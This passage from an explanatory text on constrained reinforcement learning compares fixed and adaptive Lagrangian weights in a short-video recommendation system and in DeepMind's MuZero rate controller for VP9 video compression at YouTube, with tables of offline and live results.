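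The replacement works in two stages. The first trains a separate policy for each of the other responses. The second trains a policy for watch time and keeps it close to the earlier ones. With one earlier policy, the target is

new probability of a video ∝ probability under the earlier policy × exp(A/λ),

where A is the video's advantage in watch time. If two videos are equally likely under the earlier policy and their advantages differ by 0.1, then λ = 0.1 makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and λ = 0.01 about 22,000 times. A larger λ therefore protects the other responses more.

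The multiplier remains, but it is preset and is the same for every constraint. The update does not compare the number of likes or comments with a minimum. When the researchers tried five values on logged data, interactions were best at λ = 0.0001 and declined at lower and higher values.

The logged data are also a partial test of the first reason. A weighted-sum method with a single value estimate raised watch time by 1.70% over a policy that imitated the logged recommendations, but it raised "hate" responses by 28.1%. With a separate value estimate for each response, watch time rose by 1.14% and hate responses fell by 8.5%. This supports Geibel and Wysotzki's decision to keep separate tables, however the weight is set.

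For the live test, Cai and colleagues split users at random, trained the models for a couple of days, and compared them with the platform's existing ranking model over one day.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| First stage only (interactions) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

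The researchers regard changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant on this platform. By that standard, the two-stage method's lead over the weighted sum was significant for shares and downloads, but its lead of 0.07 percentage points in watch time was not. Comments fell under all three methods. The paper does not specify how large a fall the platform would accept, so readers cannot tell whether the final policy is feasible.

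The result is also weak evidence against adaptive weights, because the live comparison may have been between two methods with fixed weights. Cai and colleagues attribute the weighted-sum method to Tessler and colleagues, who use an adaptive multiplier, but describe its multipliers as pre-specified and give no update rule. The platform later adopted the two-stage method in full.

### Video compression at YouTube

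A video encoder decides how strongly to compress each frame. Lighter compression preserves quality but uses more data. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make this decision for VP9, a widely used video format. The reward is the finished video's quality, measured by pixel errors. The cost is its bitrate, the amount of data per second. The threshold is a target bitrate between 256 and 768 kilobits per second. Their algorithm, MuZero, is not model-free, because it learns a model of the encoder and plans with it during training, but the problem of setting the weight is the same.

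The limit applies to each video separately, and no single multiplier suits all of them. Suppose the quality of a video grows as k · ln(bitrate), with k = 2 for a lecture and k = 6 for a football match. Maximising quality minus λ times bitrate gives a bitrate of k/λ. At λ = 0.01, the lecture gets 200 kbps and the match 600 kbps. If the limit is 400 kbps, the average equals the limit, but the lecture leaves half of it unused and the match exceeds it by half. The correct multipliers would be 0.005 for the lecture and 0.015 for the match, and both would change with the limit.

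Mandhane and colleagues tried a Lagrangian version of MuZero, but report that it was difficult to tune and did not reach a reasonable combination of quality and bitrate. Applied papers seldom report such failures, but this was a single attempt with one algorithm.

Self-competition replaced the multiplier. For each pair of video and target, the system stores running averages of the agent's quality and its excess over the target, then scores each new attempt against them.

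1. If the past average and the new attempt are both within the target, the agent gets +1 for higher quality than its average and −1 for lower quality.
2. Otherwise, it gets +1 for a smaller excess than its average and −1 for a larger one.

An agent that usually exceeds the target by 20 kbps wins if it exceeds it by only 8 kbps, whatever the quality. Once it stays within the target, it can win only by improving quality, and it loses if it exceeds the target again. Mandhane and colleagues point out that this score is equivalent to a Lagrangian with λ fixed at 1 in a problem whose state includes the running averages. A constant is enough because quality and excess never affect the same score. The drawback is that the agent must encode each pair of video and target several times, and 20,000 training videos with five targets make 100,000 pairs.

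A second version subtracts 0.005 times the excess from the quality, in decibels, before comparing the result with the average. This brings back a fixed exchange rate between bitrate and quality, under which using 100 kbps less than the target counts as much as gaining half a decibel of quality. The researchers took the rate from the average relation between quality and bitrate in the training videos, and small changes to it made little difference.

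They tested both versions offline on 3062 clips at nine targets each, against the standard VP9 controller.

| Controller | Bitrate at equal quality | Above target | More than 5% above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reference | 64.00% | 6.13% |
| Self-competition | −4.72% | 20.34% | 2.04% |
| With exchange rate | −6.28% | 16.10% | 2.25% |

Even the best version exceeded the target in about one case in six. This is tolerable in video compression, where small excesses do little harm, but it would not be in a chemical plant. The savings also depend on the measure of quality. They were only 0.53% and 1.88% by VMAF, which estimates how good a video looks to people.

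*MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (DeepMind, 2022) reported an average bitrate reduction of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic, and Google DeepMind (2023) repeated this launch figure. The company did not publish how often the controller exceeded the target in live use, so the 4% shows that the controller saved data in use but not how well it kept to its constraint.

The controller also handled slideshows badly, which these averages don't show. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, described the problem in the *Fortune* article *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022), but DeepMind left it out of its own announcement. The controller used data on the transitions, where the picture changes most, and left too little for the slides that people want to see. YouTube's engineers added fixed rules for such videos. Adjusting a multiplier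 on bitrate would probably not have helped, because the error was in how the controller divided the data between frames.
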